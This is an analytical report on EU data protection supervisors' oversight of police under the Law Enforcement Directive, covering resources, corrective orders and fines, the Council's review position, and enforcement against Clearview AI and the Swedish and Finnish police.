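The Belgian supervisor has the most posts of these, 12 including its board, but only eight or nine people can work full time on oversight. They supervise 178 local police forces, a federal police force with 52 entities, the unit that analyses air passenger data, and the police inspectorate. They also have duties unrelated to data protection, such as an annual check of the crime statistics that determine where telecom companies must retain phone data. In 2024 the supervisor carried out 14 inspections on its own initiative. At that rate, inspecting every local force would take about 13 years, even if each inspection covered a different one.

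Ireland's Data Protection Commission had six people working on the LED in 2022, or 3.06% of its staff, and seven in 2025, or 2.51%. Those percentages imply that the whole authority grew from about 196 people to about 279, so it gained some 80 people while its LED team gained one. In Sweden, the LED team grew from four to six, slightly faster than the authority as a whole.

Croatia's authority reported zero staff for the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) in every year. It also reported five inspections following complaints, so the zero probably means that no post is dedicated to this work. Romania's authority has no staff working exclusively on the LED. The Dutch authority spreads the work over several departments and gave no staff number. It reported a total budget of €49.8 million for 2025 and said it would need €100 million to be fully effective across all its tasks. Estonia's authority,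 with two people, considered its resources adequate for now but not for the audits of the new EU databases.

### Expertise

Twenty authorities reported problems with expertise or IT. Sixteen said they lacked IT resources, and five that they lacked expertise in criminal law. Nine said they did not know enough about the technologies police use, and six that they did not know enough about how police work in practice.

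The Belgian supervisor, which has one IT expert, wrote that it is "simply impossible to keep up" with the technologies that forces are testing or using. It added that prosecutors and investigating judges cannot keep track either. If that is right, the prior authorisation that the AI Act requires for live facial recognition is a weaker safeguard, because a judge who does not understand how the software produces a match will find it hard to assess whether a search is proportionate.

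Ireland's Data Protection Commission complained that the available training on the LED covers the law but little of the technology, and asked for courses that bring lawyers and engineers together. Other authorities suggested secondments from the police or access to test versions of police systems.

The EDPB has a pool of outside experts that authorities can call on, but no authority used it for LED work. The EDPB's summary overstates the authorities' answers in reporting that 26 saw no need, since Croatia, Estonia and Sweden left the space for an explanation empty. The Belgian supervisor thought that outsiders unfamiliar with the national legislation could offer only rather theoretical help. Another authority must conduct its proceedings in the national language, which rules out most foreign experts.

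### Consultation before a system or a law

Police in 11 states never used the Article 28 procedure for consulting the supervisor about new high-risk systems. Nine supervisors said the consultations they received concerned new technology such as AI, biometrics and facial recognition.

The Belgian supervisor received 64 consultation requests, the Swedish authority seven, the Dutch one and the Irish none. Most of the Swedish requests concerned using facial recognition to investigate crime, and their number rose from none in 2022 to four in the first eight months of 2025. A force normally decides for itself whether its plans are risky enough to require consultation. Forces evidently set very different thresholds, since Belgian police probably do not introduce 64 times as many risky systems as Dutch police.

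A supervisor can limit this discretion by publishing a list of operations that police must always submit. The LED permits such a list but does not require it, and nineteen supervisors have not published one. Supervisors can also get the same result without a list. Belgium has no formal list, but its supervisor says the police know they must submit camera and biometric systems.

Eleven authorities said that their governments had not systematically consulted them on draft legislation. This answer is more serious than the one about lists, because the LED requires governments to consult them. The Belgian supervisor received 135 requests for advice on legislation and the Dutch authority 24, so governments that take the duty seriously can meet it.

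### Complaints, inspections and breach reports

Most complaints under the LED concern access to police files and the correction of errors, which 21 authorities listed among the most frequent subjects. Few complaints lead to an inspection. Ireland received 119 complaints and the Netherlands 153, and neither carried out an inspection in response to any of them. The Dutch authority said that complaints usually do not meet its criteria for further investigation, and that some people go to court over this.

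Complaint totals also depend on how a state lets people exercise their rights. The Belgian police supervisor received 135 complaints, but 2,185 people asked it to check police files on their behalf, because Belgian law gives them only this indirect access. In Ireland, where people can ask the police directly, there were two such requests.

Six authorities reported difficulties with inspections. In one country, some forces refused to hand over information or let the supervisor see it only on police premises. In some cases there, police systems had deleted the logs that would have shown who looked up a record. Cases against individual officers for unauthorised searches passed their time limit because the prosecutor took too long over a preliminary investigation. Another authority observed that a force can change its practices before an announced visit.

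Police must also report data breaches, such as a lost device or a file sent to the wrong person. Dutch authorities reported 806 breaches under the LED, and their supervisor advised or ordered measures in about seven of them, going by the percentages it gave. Ireland's supervisor received 244 reports and had done neither in any of them. It said it was still engaging with some of the bodies concerned and that these cases can take a long time. Many reports probably need no response because the force has already fixed the problem by the time it reports it.

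Even so, the breach reports are a useful precedent for the notices that police must send under the AI Act after each live use of facial recognition. Both create a record, but supervisors can act on it only if they have staff to read it.

### Powers to fine

All 16 authorities that can impose fines under the LED reported limits on that power. One can impose fines for only a limited number of infringements, and another cannot fine public bodies. In Spain, a 2022 amendment moved the power to punish certain infringements from the supervisory authorities to officials in the executive branch, so the government now decides whether to penalise its own police for these infringements.

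The Dutch authority reported that it can fine a police force up to €870,000 for breaching its duties as a data controller, but only up to €87,000 for breaching people's rights, for instance by wrongly refusing someone access to their data. Under the GDPR, the higher maximum applies to breaches of people's rights. The authority cannot fine the police at all for breaching the basic principles of data protection or for unlawfully sending data outside the EU. It gave the example of a municipality and a police force that both process data unlawfully, where it can impose a dissuasive fine on the municipality but not on the police.

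Sweden's maximum is SEK 5 million or SEK 10 million (around €900,000), depending on the infringement. The Dutch and Swedish authorities each imposed one fine in the 44 months, of €50,000 and €26,000 respectively, both far below their maximums. A higher maximum would therefore not have changed the outcome of either case, though it might have affected how seriously police forces took the possibility of a fine.

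Only three authorities call their corrective powers insufficient, and one of them, the Dutch authority, can fine the police. At least nine of the 11 authorities that cannot issue fines must therefore consider their powers effective. They may be right, because a fine on a police force mostly moves public money from one budget to another, while an order to stop using a database directly affects police work.

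### The 18 orders limiting processing

The strongest corrective power is to order a limit or ban on processing. The EDPB's table of these orders covers 26 authorities and omits Portugal. It has separate columns for the Schengen Information System, an EU database of wanted people, missing people and objects, and for the Visa Information System, but all the orders listed concern other systems.

| Country | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) | Total |
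|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Ireland | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyprus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Germany | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slovakia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 18 |

Of the other 20 authorities, 18 reported no such orders in any of the four years. Hungary's row is blank for these systems and Estonia's has a figure only for 2025, so neither should count as a zero.

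These are counts of cases, and one case can include several measures. Ireland reported two cases for 2023. In one, the Data Protection Commission imposed several temporary bans on an organisation because the processing had no legal basis. In the other, it limited a different organisation's processing as unlawful or excessive. Germany's single order may be an undercount because its combined answer has gaps.

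Belgium has less than 3% of the EU's population but issued 61% of the orders. Its supervisor oversees only the police, whereas many others are also responsible for prisons or prosecutors. It can access the main police databases directly from its own offices, spends most of its time on the police, and carried out 53 inspections on its own initiative, compared with two by the Dutch authority and none by Croatia's. This is a likelier explanation for the number of orders than worse data handling by Belgian police, which nothing in the replies points to.

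This explanation does not account for the fall in the Belgian supervisor's orders from eight in 2022 to none in the first eight months of 2025, while its staff grew from eight to 11. Its own-initiative inspections also fell, from 21 in 2022 to two in those eight months. The supervisor did not explain the decline in its reply. Police may have corrected the worst faults after the first orders. Litigation also increased, with five court challenges to the supervisor's decisions in 2023 and 2024, some disputing whether it has legal personality. With 12 people, the supervisor has to take time from inspections to defend itself in court.

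Supervisors have also made little use of the courts. Two had reported breaches of their national LED law to judicial authorities, and four had started or joined legal proceedings.

### The same authorities under the GDPR

The GDPR figures are much larger. According to the Commission's 2024 report, authorities had imposed more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion under the GDPR and were receiving over 100,000 complaints a year. No comparable totals exist for the LED, and a direct comparison would be unfair because the GDPR covers millions of companies and the LED a few thousand public bodies at most.

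Comparisons within one country are more informative. Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed €530.8 million in GDPR fines in 2025, according to *A Record Breaking Year*, a summary by the law firm William Fry. All but less than €1 million of that was a single fine on TikTok for transferring European users' data to China. The Commission imposed no fines under the LED in 44 months, apparently because Irish law gives it no power to do so.

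The same summary lists 1,280 Irish complaints in 2025 about access to personal data under the GDPR, up 42% in a year. The Irish Commission received 16 complaints of all kinds under the LED in the first eight months of 2025, or about one for every 50 GDPR access complaints if the rate held. By that measure, an authority with 2.5% of its staff on police data is not neglecting it. Belgium's general data protection authority received 1,394 complaints in 2025. The country's police supervisor had received 38 by the end of August, though another 516 people had asked it to check their files.

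Complaints are a poor measure of how much supervision the police need, however. A customer who gets an unwanted email from a shop knows that the shop has her address, but someone whose face the police have compared with a database usually doesn't know it happened. The Irish access complaints under the GDPR often grew out of another grievance, such as a quarrel with an employer or poor customer service, which gave many of the people complaining a reason to ask for their files. With police databases, a supervisor has to look for problems on its own initiative.

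Enforcing the GDPR leaves data protection authorities less time to inspect police databases. In most countries the same authority enforces both the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive. It must deal with every complaint under either law, but it can postpone an inspection of a police database indefinitely. Many of the authorities' staff interviewed for the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' 2024 study of the GDPR said that the volume of complaints kept them from starting their own investigations.

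### If the powers are effective, why so few orders?

The wording of the question partly explains this. It asked whether the authorities considered their corrective powers effective. An authority can reasonably say yes because it can legally order a force to delete a file and the force would have to obey, even if it has never given such an order. The form appears to have asked only the authorities that answered no for an explanation, so the 24 that answered yes gave none.

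The authorities gave several harmless reasons for not using their powers. One said that police usually change their behaviour once it points out a fault, so no order is needed. Two mentioned the small number of complaints. Sweden's authority said that where it had not used its powers, the infringements had not been serious enough. This is credible, because it did issue four orders to comply and a fine. Police and other bodies had complied with the decisions of 21 authorities, according to those authorities.

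The Czech record supports the idea that a supervisor can succeed without a formal limiting order. The Czech row in the EDPB's table shows no such order, so a reader of the table alone would not know that an inspection led police to switch off the facial recognition system at Prague airport. However, the system had been running for seven years by then.

The Estonian authority can send letters to any institution about infringements, but says that "in many cases it will not lead to a real change". Croatia's authority used none of its corrective powers and gave no reasons. In Poland, the supervisors of the courts believe that they cannot use corrective powers over the courts, although another Polish statute lets them demand compliance.

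The number of inspections is the best available test of whether harmless reasons are enough to explain why some countries have no orders. If police generally complied, supervisors who inspected more often would find little to stop. Belgium had 53 own-initiative inspections and 11 limiting orders, and Ireland had six inspections and three orders, although some of those orders may have come from earlier inquiries. Six national replies are a small sample, and supervisors presumably inspect where they already suspect a problem. Still, the figures suggest that when a country has no orders, a lack of inspections is a more likely reason than police compliance.

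One authority explained that some police systems cannot technically comply in full with data-protection law, and that it took no measures against those that were absolutely necessary for official tasks, though it sometimes agreed alternatives with the police. So once a force depends on a system, the supervisor may tolerate a fault that it would have objected to at the design stage. The best time to stop an unlawful facial recognition system is before the police start using it, but 11 of the 27 supervisors never heard from the police at that stage.

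## What police, their data protection officers and governments report

Between 2022 and mid-2025, police in 11 member states never consulted their supervisor about a risky new system. Governments nevertheless worry that officers who can't tell whether a system counts as "high risk" may consult their supervisor unnecessarily. They raise this in the Council of the EU's *Council position and findings on the evaluation and review* (2025), their joint contribution to the Commission's second review of the LED.

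### Who has spoken for the police

The Council's position was negotiated between governments that were describing their own police, and all of them had to accept it, so it was unlikely to criticise any particular force. *Council Gives Input for Review of Data Protection Directive* (Wahl, 2025) reports that governments sent written comments from May 2025, their officials discussed a draft at three meetings that autumn, and the Council adopted it at the end of November. The position refers to "many" or "some" authorities without giving numbers, so readers can't tell how many forces have a given difficulty.

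For its 2026 report on the LED, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed police, prosecutors and the authorities that supervise them, according to the Commission's questionnaire published by the EDPB (2026). FRA presented preliminary findings to supervisors from across Europe in May (FRA, 2026). The finished report found problems with both compliance and supervision.

Interviews can explain why an officer misapplies a rule, for example because he believes any search useful to an investigation is strictly necessary. They cannot show how many searches were unlawful, and few officers would admit to one in front of an EU agency. For a separate September 2026 report on remote biometric identification, the agency also observed police at work and surveyed the public, according to the Swedish version of FRA's publications page, *Dataskydd, integritet och ny teknik*. Observation can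 reveal habits that officers do not mention in an interview.

Researchers at the Free University of Brussels (VUB) have also studied how police and other competent authorities experience the LED. They designed the project to support the Commission's review and asked how the LED affects police work and the rights of crime victims. Their public project description gives no findings.

EuroCOP, a European federation of police unions, responded to the Commission's public consultation, which closed in September 2026. In the announcement of its submission, it said that effective data protection is essential but that the rules must reflect what officers face every day. It did not name any specific duty there that it wants changed. Officers have a personal stake in these rules because, in a few states, the data protection supervisor can fine individual employees but not the force.

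### What has improved, according to governments

The Council credits the LED with making police more aware of data protection, more accountable and more careful about security. It also says that common rules have made forces more willing to share operational information with each other and with Europol, the EU's police agency.

Governments report that people are making more requests to see or erase their data. Many forces now have standard forms and dedicated contact points, and the Council believes that many can answer most requests within about a month, though the LED sets no fixed deadline and requires only an answer without undue delay. The GDPR gives companies one month, with extensions for complex cases.

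The Commission had already noted similar progress in its 2022 review. According to VUB's summary, forces were investing more in systems designed to protect privacy and were reporting data breaches, but guidance, training and the assessment of breaches varied between countries.

### The duties that police find hardest

Forces complain most about keeping a register of everything they do with personal data, carrying out impact assessments, and answering access requests that cover many years or large files. People do not have to say which records they want, so someone who has reported burglaries, witnessed an accident and spent a night in custody can ask for everything. An officer must then search several databases and check each entry for information about other people or open investigations. The Council accepts that people need not give reasons for a request, but suggests that forces share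 ways of agreeing with applicants on a narrower search.

Police also have trouble transferring personal data outside the EU. The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. By November 2025 the Commission had adopted only one under the LED, for the United Kingdom, although the Council had asked for more in 2021. For most other countries, police need a binding agreement with suitable safeguards or must assess all the circumstances of the transfer themselves. Some forces find that assessment unworkable because they cannot get reliable information about the other country's law. The same rules can prevent them from using cloud services that send data outside the EU. The police have a good case, since only the Commission can adopt adequacy decisions.

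The Council sees a tension between modern investigations that involve large collections of data and the principle that police may use data only for a defined purpose. If police seize a server holding two million messages, the LED requires a specific purpose for processing them, and allows police to process messages that reveal someone's health or religion only if strictly necessary. Police cannot know which messages those are until software has gone through all of them.

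A legislature could resolve much of this problem by regulating the first sorting of data as a separate step, with its own time limit and a duty to delete irrelevant data. EDRi's evaluation found that none of the five countries it studied had a sufficiently detailed law on analysing very large datasets. The Council recommends exchanging good practice but does not mention legislation, although the governments could close this gap themselves.

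Police also often cannot tell which data-protection law applies. A border guard checking a tourist's visa normally works under the GDPR, but the LED applies once he suspects the tourist of smuggling. When a force trains face-matching software on old custody photographs, the GDPR may apply because the force is developing a product, or the LED may apply because it is preparing to investigate crime. Only the GDPR gives the people in the photographs a right to object. Governments had raised the problem before the Commission's 2022 report, and the Council wants the EDPB to issue guidelines on where the boundary lies.

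The Council expects the AI Act to raise similar questions. Under the LED, data about a person's body or behaviour are biometric only if they allow or confirm unique identification, a condition the AI Act's definition omits. The LED also requires logs of who consulted a record, when and why, whereas the AI Act's rules for remote biometric identification require the system to record which database it searched and which image produced a match. A force using such software will need both logs, because a supervisor could not tell from the AI Act's log alone why an officer ran the search.

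### Is supervision already too strict?

The Council asks for guidance, exchanges of practice and more adequacy decisions, but not for amendments to the LED. The strongest criticism of supervision comes from Germany. In a Bundesrat motion, Bavaria asks the chamber to declare that courts and supervisors increasingly treat even typical police data processing as a serious interference with fundamental rights. The right at stake is informational self-determination, which the German Constitutional Court recognised in 1983. It is a person's right to decide how others use information about her.

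In German law, a more serious interference requires a more precise statute and stronger safeguards. If storing a witness's phone number counted as serious, the legislature would have to write detailed rules for one of the most ordinary tasks in an investigation. According to the motion, this way of weighing rights is no longer consistent with how the law treats other fundamental rights. The motion calls for a risk-based directive without duplicate structures.

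The complaint about duplication is partly justified, since the supervisor, the police force's own data protection officer, a prosecutor and later a trial court may all examine the same search. However, German courts base much of their standard on the constitution, and a lighter directive would not change that. The supervisors' figures also do not show frequent intervention. Germany's authorities reported one order limiting processing in 44 months, though that may be an undercount. Supervisors can also affect police work through advice and criticism without issuing an order, and the Bavarian motion may reflect the experience of forces that changed their plans after such advice.

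### Data protection officers inside police forces

According to the Council of the EU's overview of the LED, a police force must appoint a data protection officer to help it comply with the rules. The officer advises the force on its duties and impact assessments, checks how staff handle data, trains them, and deals with the supervisory authority. Member states may exempt courts and other independent judicial authorities acting in their judicial capacity. Several small forces can share one officer, and an existing employee can do the job part time.

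The LED protects these officers less than the GDPR does:

| Matter | GDPR | LED |
|---|---|---|
| Early involvement, resources and access to data | Required | Required |
| Freedom from instructions | Required | Only a recital says that officers should be able to act independently, in line with national law |
| Protection from dismissal or penalty for doing the job | Required | Not mentioned |
| Direct reporting to top management | Required | Not mentioned |
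| Ban on conflicting duties | Required | Not mentioned |

Under the GDPR, a bank cannot dismiss its data protection officer for objecting to a new scoring system, but whether a police chief can dismiss one for a similar objection depends on national law. Section 6 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act gives data protection officers in federal public bodies, including the federal police, protections close to the GDPR's. A member state that copied only the articles of the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) would not give its police forces' data protection officers these protections.

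Governments and supervisors largely agree about the role of data protection officers. The Council of the EU says that these officers have improved compliance, but that forces find it difficult to give them both a strong internal position and independence. An officer who attends planning meetings hears about new software early enough to change it, but may later have to audit a system he helped design. If he stays away to remain independent, he may not learn about the system until the force has signed the contract. The EDPB wants states to strengthen the role. FRA's report also identifies the officers' role and resources as a problem, and the agency interviewed police as well as supervisors, so the concern is not limited to supervisors.

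Liam Behan, the data protection officer of Ireland's national police, worked in its immigration bureau for 11 years and then in its data protection unit from 2018, according to CPDP's conference programme *Enforcing Data Protection in Law Enforcement* (2026). An insider knows how officers use their databases, something six supervisors admitted they did not know well enough. But he also has to criticise longtime colleagues.

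The data protection officer will matter for facial recognition because a police force need not involve anyone from outside in the fundamental rights impact assessment that the AI Act requires. Article 27 doesn't give the officer a role in it either. But the LED requires the force to involve the officer in all data protection matters, and the Council has asked for guidance on combining the fundamental rights assessment with the data protection impact assessment. If forces combine them, the officer may be the only person who reviews the whole plan without being responsible for making it succeed. Any national law on police AI should therefore protect the officer from pressure.

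The Council suggests that an EU-level training framework and exchanges of good practice could further help data protection officers. The Commission already funds a network for data protection officers from police and other competent authorities, EU justice and home affairs agencies and the European Public Prosecutor's Office. Common training would help with the shortage of expertise, but it would not stop a police chief from ignoring an officer's advice.

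### Where supervisors give a different account

The Council of the EU reports that governments systematically consult supervisors on draft laws about personal data, but eleven supervisors told the Commission that their governments do not. The supervisors' answers are better evidence because a supervisor knows whether a draft has reached it. Governments and supervisors may also understand "systematically" differently. If a ministry sends nine drafts out of ten, it and its supervisor could sincerely give different answers.

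The disagreement over new systems is easier to settle. The Council attributes unnecessary consultations to unclear terms, including "new technologies", and proposes a uniform method for impact assessments. Unnecessary consultations may well be a problem in Belgium, where the police supervisor received 64 requests, but they cannot be one in countries where supervisors received none. Clearer criteria would spare Belgian police some requests and make it harder for forces elsewhere to decide that nothing they buy is risky. Supervisors could supply such criteria by publishing lists of high-risk operations, which 19 of them have not done.

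Governments' and supervisors' accounts of access requests are compatible. Governments say that police forces answer most people promptly and justify their refusals, while 21 supervisors list access and correction among the most frequent subjects of complaints. People whose requests succeeded have no reason to complain, so supervisors mostly see the failures. A government's general assurance cannot establish that a particular refusal was justified, but a supervisor can check. The Commission's July 2026 proceedings against six states over data-protection rights also suggest that some difficulties come from national laws, which even a prompt and careful force has to follow.

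Most of the Council's proposed remedies would give supervisors more work. It wants guidance on access requests, the boundary between the GDPR and the LED, and how the LED and the AI Act fit together, as well as practical advice to individual forces on reducing paperwork. Seventeen supervisors think they have too few resources for LED work. The Council's position does not discuss supervisors' budgets or staffing, which are the governments' own responsibility.

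## Enforcement decisions against police and against companies

Clearview AI, an American company, sells face searches to police. Officers in Sweden and Finland tried the service in 2019 and 2020 without their forces' approval, and the supervisory authorities of both countries later acted against the police under the national laws that transpose the LED. Other authorities acted against the company under the GDPR. Because these decisions all concern the same product, they allow a closer comparison of the two laws than national totals of fines and orders do.

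Four member states fined Clearview a total of €90.5 million, and by April 2025 the company had paid nothing. The Swedish data protection authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000, and the Finnish authority reprimanded the Finnish police. Both forces had stopped using Clearview before the decisions.

### How the service works

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, describes in detail how Clearview's service works in *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022). Clearview copies every picture it can reach without logging in that shows a face, including pictures from social networks, employers' websites, blogs, news articles and online videos. It turns each face into a biometric template and stores the templates in a searchable database. A police officer uploads a photograph, such as a still from a security camera, and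 receives all the pictures with a similar template, with the web address of each.

The Swedish authority put the number of images in the company's database at three billion in early 2021. By October 2022 the database held more than twenty billion, including pictures of children. The company excluded only a few hundred web addresses belonging to popular adult sites.

### The fines on the company

Clearview has no office in the EU, but the GDPR applies to a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU (Article 3(2)(b)). The CNIL concluded that Clearview's processing does. A photograph combined with its web address often leads to the person's social media account, and from there to their job, habits and opinions. An officer who repeats the search a year later can see what has changed. In the CNIL's view, Clearview need not intend to monitor anyone,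 because the GDPR requires only that the processing be related to monitoring.

A company with a European headquarters deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where that headquarters is. Clearview has none, so every national authority could act against it, but only on behalf of people in its own country, as heise online's *Clearview* explains. The result was four separate fines:

| Country | Date | Fine | Orders |
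|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and processing data on people in Italy, erase it, appoint a representative in the EU |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and processing data on people in Greece, delete it immediately |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis, answer access requests, then delete the data, all within two months |
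| Netherlands | Announced 3 September 2024 | €30.5 million | Orders carrying further penalties of more than €5 million for non-compliance |

The legal grounds were much the same everywhere. According to EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022), the Italian authority found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the data and rejected its claim to a legitimate interest. It also found that Clearview had broken the rules on transparency, purpose and storage, and had not responded in time to people who asked for their data. According to EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022), the Greek authority relied on similar articles, including the one on sensitive data.

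Press reports prompted the Italian investigation, and four complaints and two alerts from privacy organisations followed. The Greek investigation began with a complaint that the digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2022) filed for one of its members in May 2021, 14 months before the fine. The group coordinated with Privacy International, the Hermes Center and noyb, which filed complaints with other authorities at the same time. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* explains that they coordinated because earlier complaints and decisions, including the Swedish one, had been isolated, although the problem crossed borders.

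The French case against Clearview took 29 months from the first complaints, in May 2020, to the fine. Clearview answered the CNIL's questionnaire that November, but it did not respond to the order to comply that the CNIL sent a year later, or to two reminders. It sent no one to the hearing. Clearview gave no proof of compliance in the two months after the fine, so the CNIL added a penalty of €5.2 million, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023).

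Austria's data protection authority chose a narrower remedy. It ordered Clearview to delete one complainant's data and appoint an EU representative, but imposed no fine or general ban, according to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*. A lawyer at noyb objected that the processing seemed to count as illegal only for people who complained.

### Why nobody has collected the money

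The Greek newsroom Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia investigated what happened to Clearview's fines. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) found that the company had paid none of them and apparently had not deleted the data.

Greece's data protection authority could not deliver its decision against Clearview. It sent the decision through the foreign ministry to the Greek consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its legal address, but in September 2024 the consulate noted that no representative had come to collect it. Italy tried the same route and received no reply, and its state lawyers suggested hiring an American law firm.

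Even if the fine had been delivered to Clearview, it would have been hard to collect. Clearview has no known assets in the EU for a tax office to seize, and no treaty obliges American courts to enforce a European administrative fine. A 2021 study for the EDPB had already warned that many countries, including the United States, do not recognise such fines. The Greek authority chose the maximum partly for its symbolic weight, and an official told Solomon that the authority did not expect to be paid.

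In April 2025 the Italian authority was still trying to collect its fine from Clearview AI, and one of its commissioners was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify the company formally, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025). In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers.

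Clearview denies that the GDPR applies to it. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reports that after the Dutch fine, Clearview's chief legal officer said it had no place of business or customers in the EU, and that the company called the decision unenforceable. A former chief executive argued that the company could not delete French residents' data because a photograph does not reveal citizenship. This argument is weak because the GDPR protects people who are in the EU whatever their citizenship, and not knowing where someone lives is a poor reason for keeping their face template. Clearview also told the Hamburg authority in an earlier case that it had deleted certain data, so deletion is possible at least for a person who can be identified.

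### The British appeal

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, is the only European country where Clearview has fought its case in court. The British regulator fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and served an enforcement notice, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A tribunal held in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal allowed the regulator's appeal in part in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026.

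*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges must decide whether Clearview monitors behaviour itself, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether the law exempts that work because the customers are foreign states engaged in policing or national security. Privacy International, which supports the regulator, argued that a state may claim such an exemption for its own activities but a private supplier may not.

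The outcome will not bind courts in the EU, but the argument matters there because the wording is almost identical. If Clearview is right, a company could build a database of European faces for police outside Europe without falling under any European data-protection law. The LED would not apply either, because it covers only competent authorities in the member states and those working for them.

Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview also told the court an order to delete data could end its business. The company probably has some interest in exaggerating, but the statement suggests that it fears the deletion order at least as much as the fine, and that the order would achieve far more if anyone could enforce it.

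### Sweden

In February 2020 news reports suggested that Swedish police might have used Clearview. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) began questioning the police at once and issued its decision on 10 February 2021.

According to IMY's full decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt brottsdatalagen* (2021), officers used the application from autumn 2019 until 3 March 2020. Six of them worked in the national operations department, and five of those six used it in real cases to identify victims of suspected child sexual abuse and unknown people in surveillance of organised crime. Officers in the southern region also used it in child abuse investigations and tested it on pictures from an internal intelligence portal. The police had never supplied or approved the application.

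The authority found three breaches of the Criminal Data Act, Sweden's LED law:

- The police had processed biometric data without showing that this was strictly necessary.
- They had no adequate organisational measures, such as training, to ensure that staff followed the rules.
- They had not carried out an impact assessment.

The authority went further than the case required and said that police use of any service that compares faces with material collected unfiltered from the open internet probably cannot meet the strict necessity condition. It also noted that confidentiality rules must often have covered the pictures, and that the police had given no grounds for handing them to an American company.

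The fine was SEK 2.5 million (about €250,000), a quarter of the maximum. The authority also gave the police until 15 September 2021 to train their staff, notify the people whose pictures officers had uploaded, as far as secrecy allowed, and do what they could to have Clearview erase the pictures.

The police accepted the orders and appealed only against the fine. Their arguments were reasonable. They said that only a handful of about 33,000 employees had tried the free application, without telling their managers, and that no organisation can ensure that every employee always follows the rules. They also said that the officers had cropped the pictures to hide the surroundings, and that a biometric comparison can be strictly necessary in child abuse cases.

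The administrative court in Stockholm dismissed the appeal on 30 September 2021 (Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm, 2021). It accepted that the police had guidelines and training, but not that these were effective. The guidelines contained nothing specific on biometric data or face matching, and told staff to handle identifiable photographs under two statutes that parliament had since repealed. The court held that the police could not establish strict necessity afterwards, because nobody had made a legal assessment beforehand and they could not explain what Clearview had done with the pictures. A force that wants to rely on strict necessity therefore has to document its reasons before the search. The court did not rule out that a comparison could be strictly necessary in a child abuse case.

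### Finland

The Finnish trial was smaller and took longer to come to light. In early 2020, a National Bureau of Investigation unit that works against child sexual abuse tried Clearview to identify possible victims. The Finnish police's *Testing of facial recognition software by NBI reported to Data Protection Ombudsman* reports about 120 searches and one match, which led to cooperation with social services but no criminal investigation. The unit concluded that the service was unsuitable for this work in Finland.

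The National Police Board, which is legally responsible for the police's data, did not know about the trial until BuzzFeed News told it more than a year later. The bureau reported the matter internally on 8 April 2021, and the board notified the supervisor the next day. Finnish police had at first denied using Clearview, according to a headline from the broadcaster Yle listed in the AI Incident Database.

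On 20 September 2021 the deputy data protection ombudsman reprimanded the board. EDPB's *Finnish SA* (2021) records that the police had ignored the conditions for sensitive data and had not found out how long Clearview would store the pictures or whether it would pass them on. The ombudsman ordered the board to notify the affected people it could identify and to ask Clearview to erase the pictures.

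### Did the police comply?

In both countries the use had ended before the decision. The Swedish police told the court that they stopped as soon as their data protection officer advised against the use, and that nobody had resumed it. The Swedish authority noted that the use ended only after its own inquiry had begun. Both accounts can be true, since the officer gave the advice after the press reports that also led to the inquiry.

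It is much less certain that the pictures were erased. The Swedish police had to take "possible and relevant" steps to achieve this, and the Finnish police only had to ask Clearview to do it. Neither force could compel Clearview, which had ignored several European regulators. A supervisor cannot retrieve pictures that officers have already sent, even though it can stop them from uploading more.

Clearview's much larger fine was justified because the company collected billions of pictures of people with no connection to any crime, whereas the police uploaded the faces of relatively few people. The difference in compliance has more to do with location than with whether the GDPR or the LED applies. Experts told Solomon that European authorities do collect fines from Google, Amazon and Meta, which have offices in the EU. Police forces are likewise always based where the supervisor can reach them.

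It was also easy for the police to obey, because the application was free, a few officers used it, and the Finnish unit did not want to keep it. The two cases show that a small sanction can be enough when police have nothing invested in a system, but they do not show how a force would respond to an order about one it relies on.

The Dutch authority has tried to put pressure on Clearview through its customers, who are within the authority's reach. When it announced its fine, it banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned organisations there that they risked heavy fines for using it, according to Fortune's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024). It has also examined whether Clearview's directors are personally liable and, Solomon reports, asked legislators to consider criminal penalties. If Clearview really has no customers left in the EU, supervisors have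 achieved one of their aims without collecting a fine. But Europeans' faces are still in the database, and police outside the EU can search for them.

### Systems that police had bought or built

In July 2019 the head of Belgium's federal police mentioned in an interview with the magazine *Knack* that Brussels Airport had facial recognition cameras. The police had installed them without the knowledge of the country's police supervisor. Its inspectors found that police had tested the software in 2017 and stopped comparing travellers with a watchlist because of false alarms, but that part of the system was still turning faces into templates. In September 2019 the supervisor ordered a temporary halt because no law permitted the processing.

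This was quick, and police were probably willing to comply because they had already found the matching unreliable. The system at Prague airport, which police did use, ran for seven years before they switched it off.

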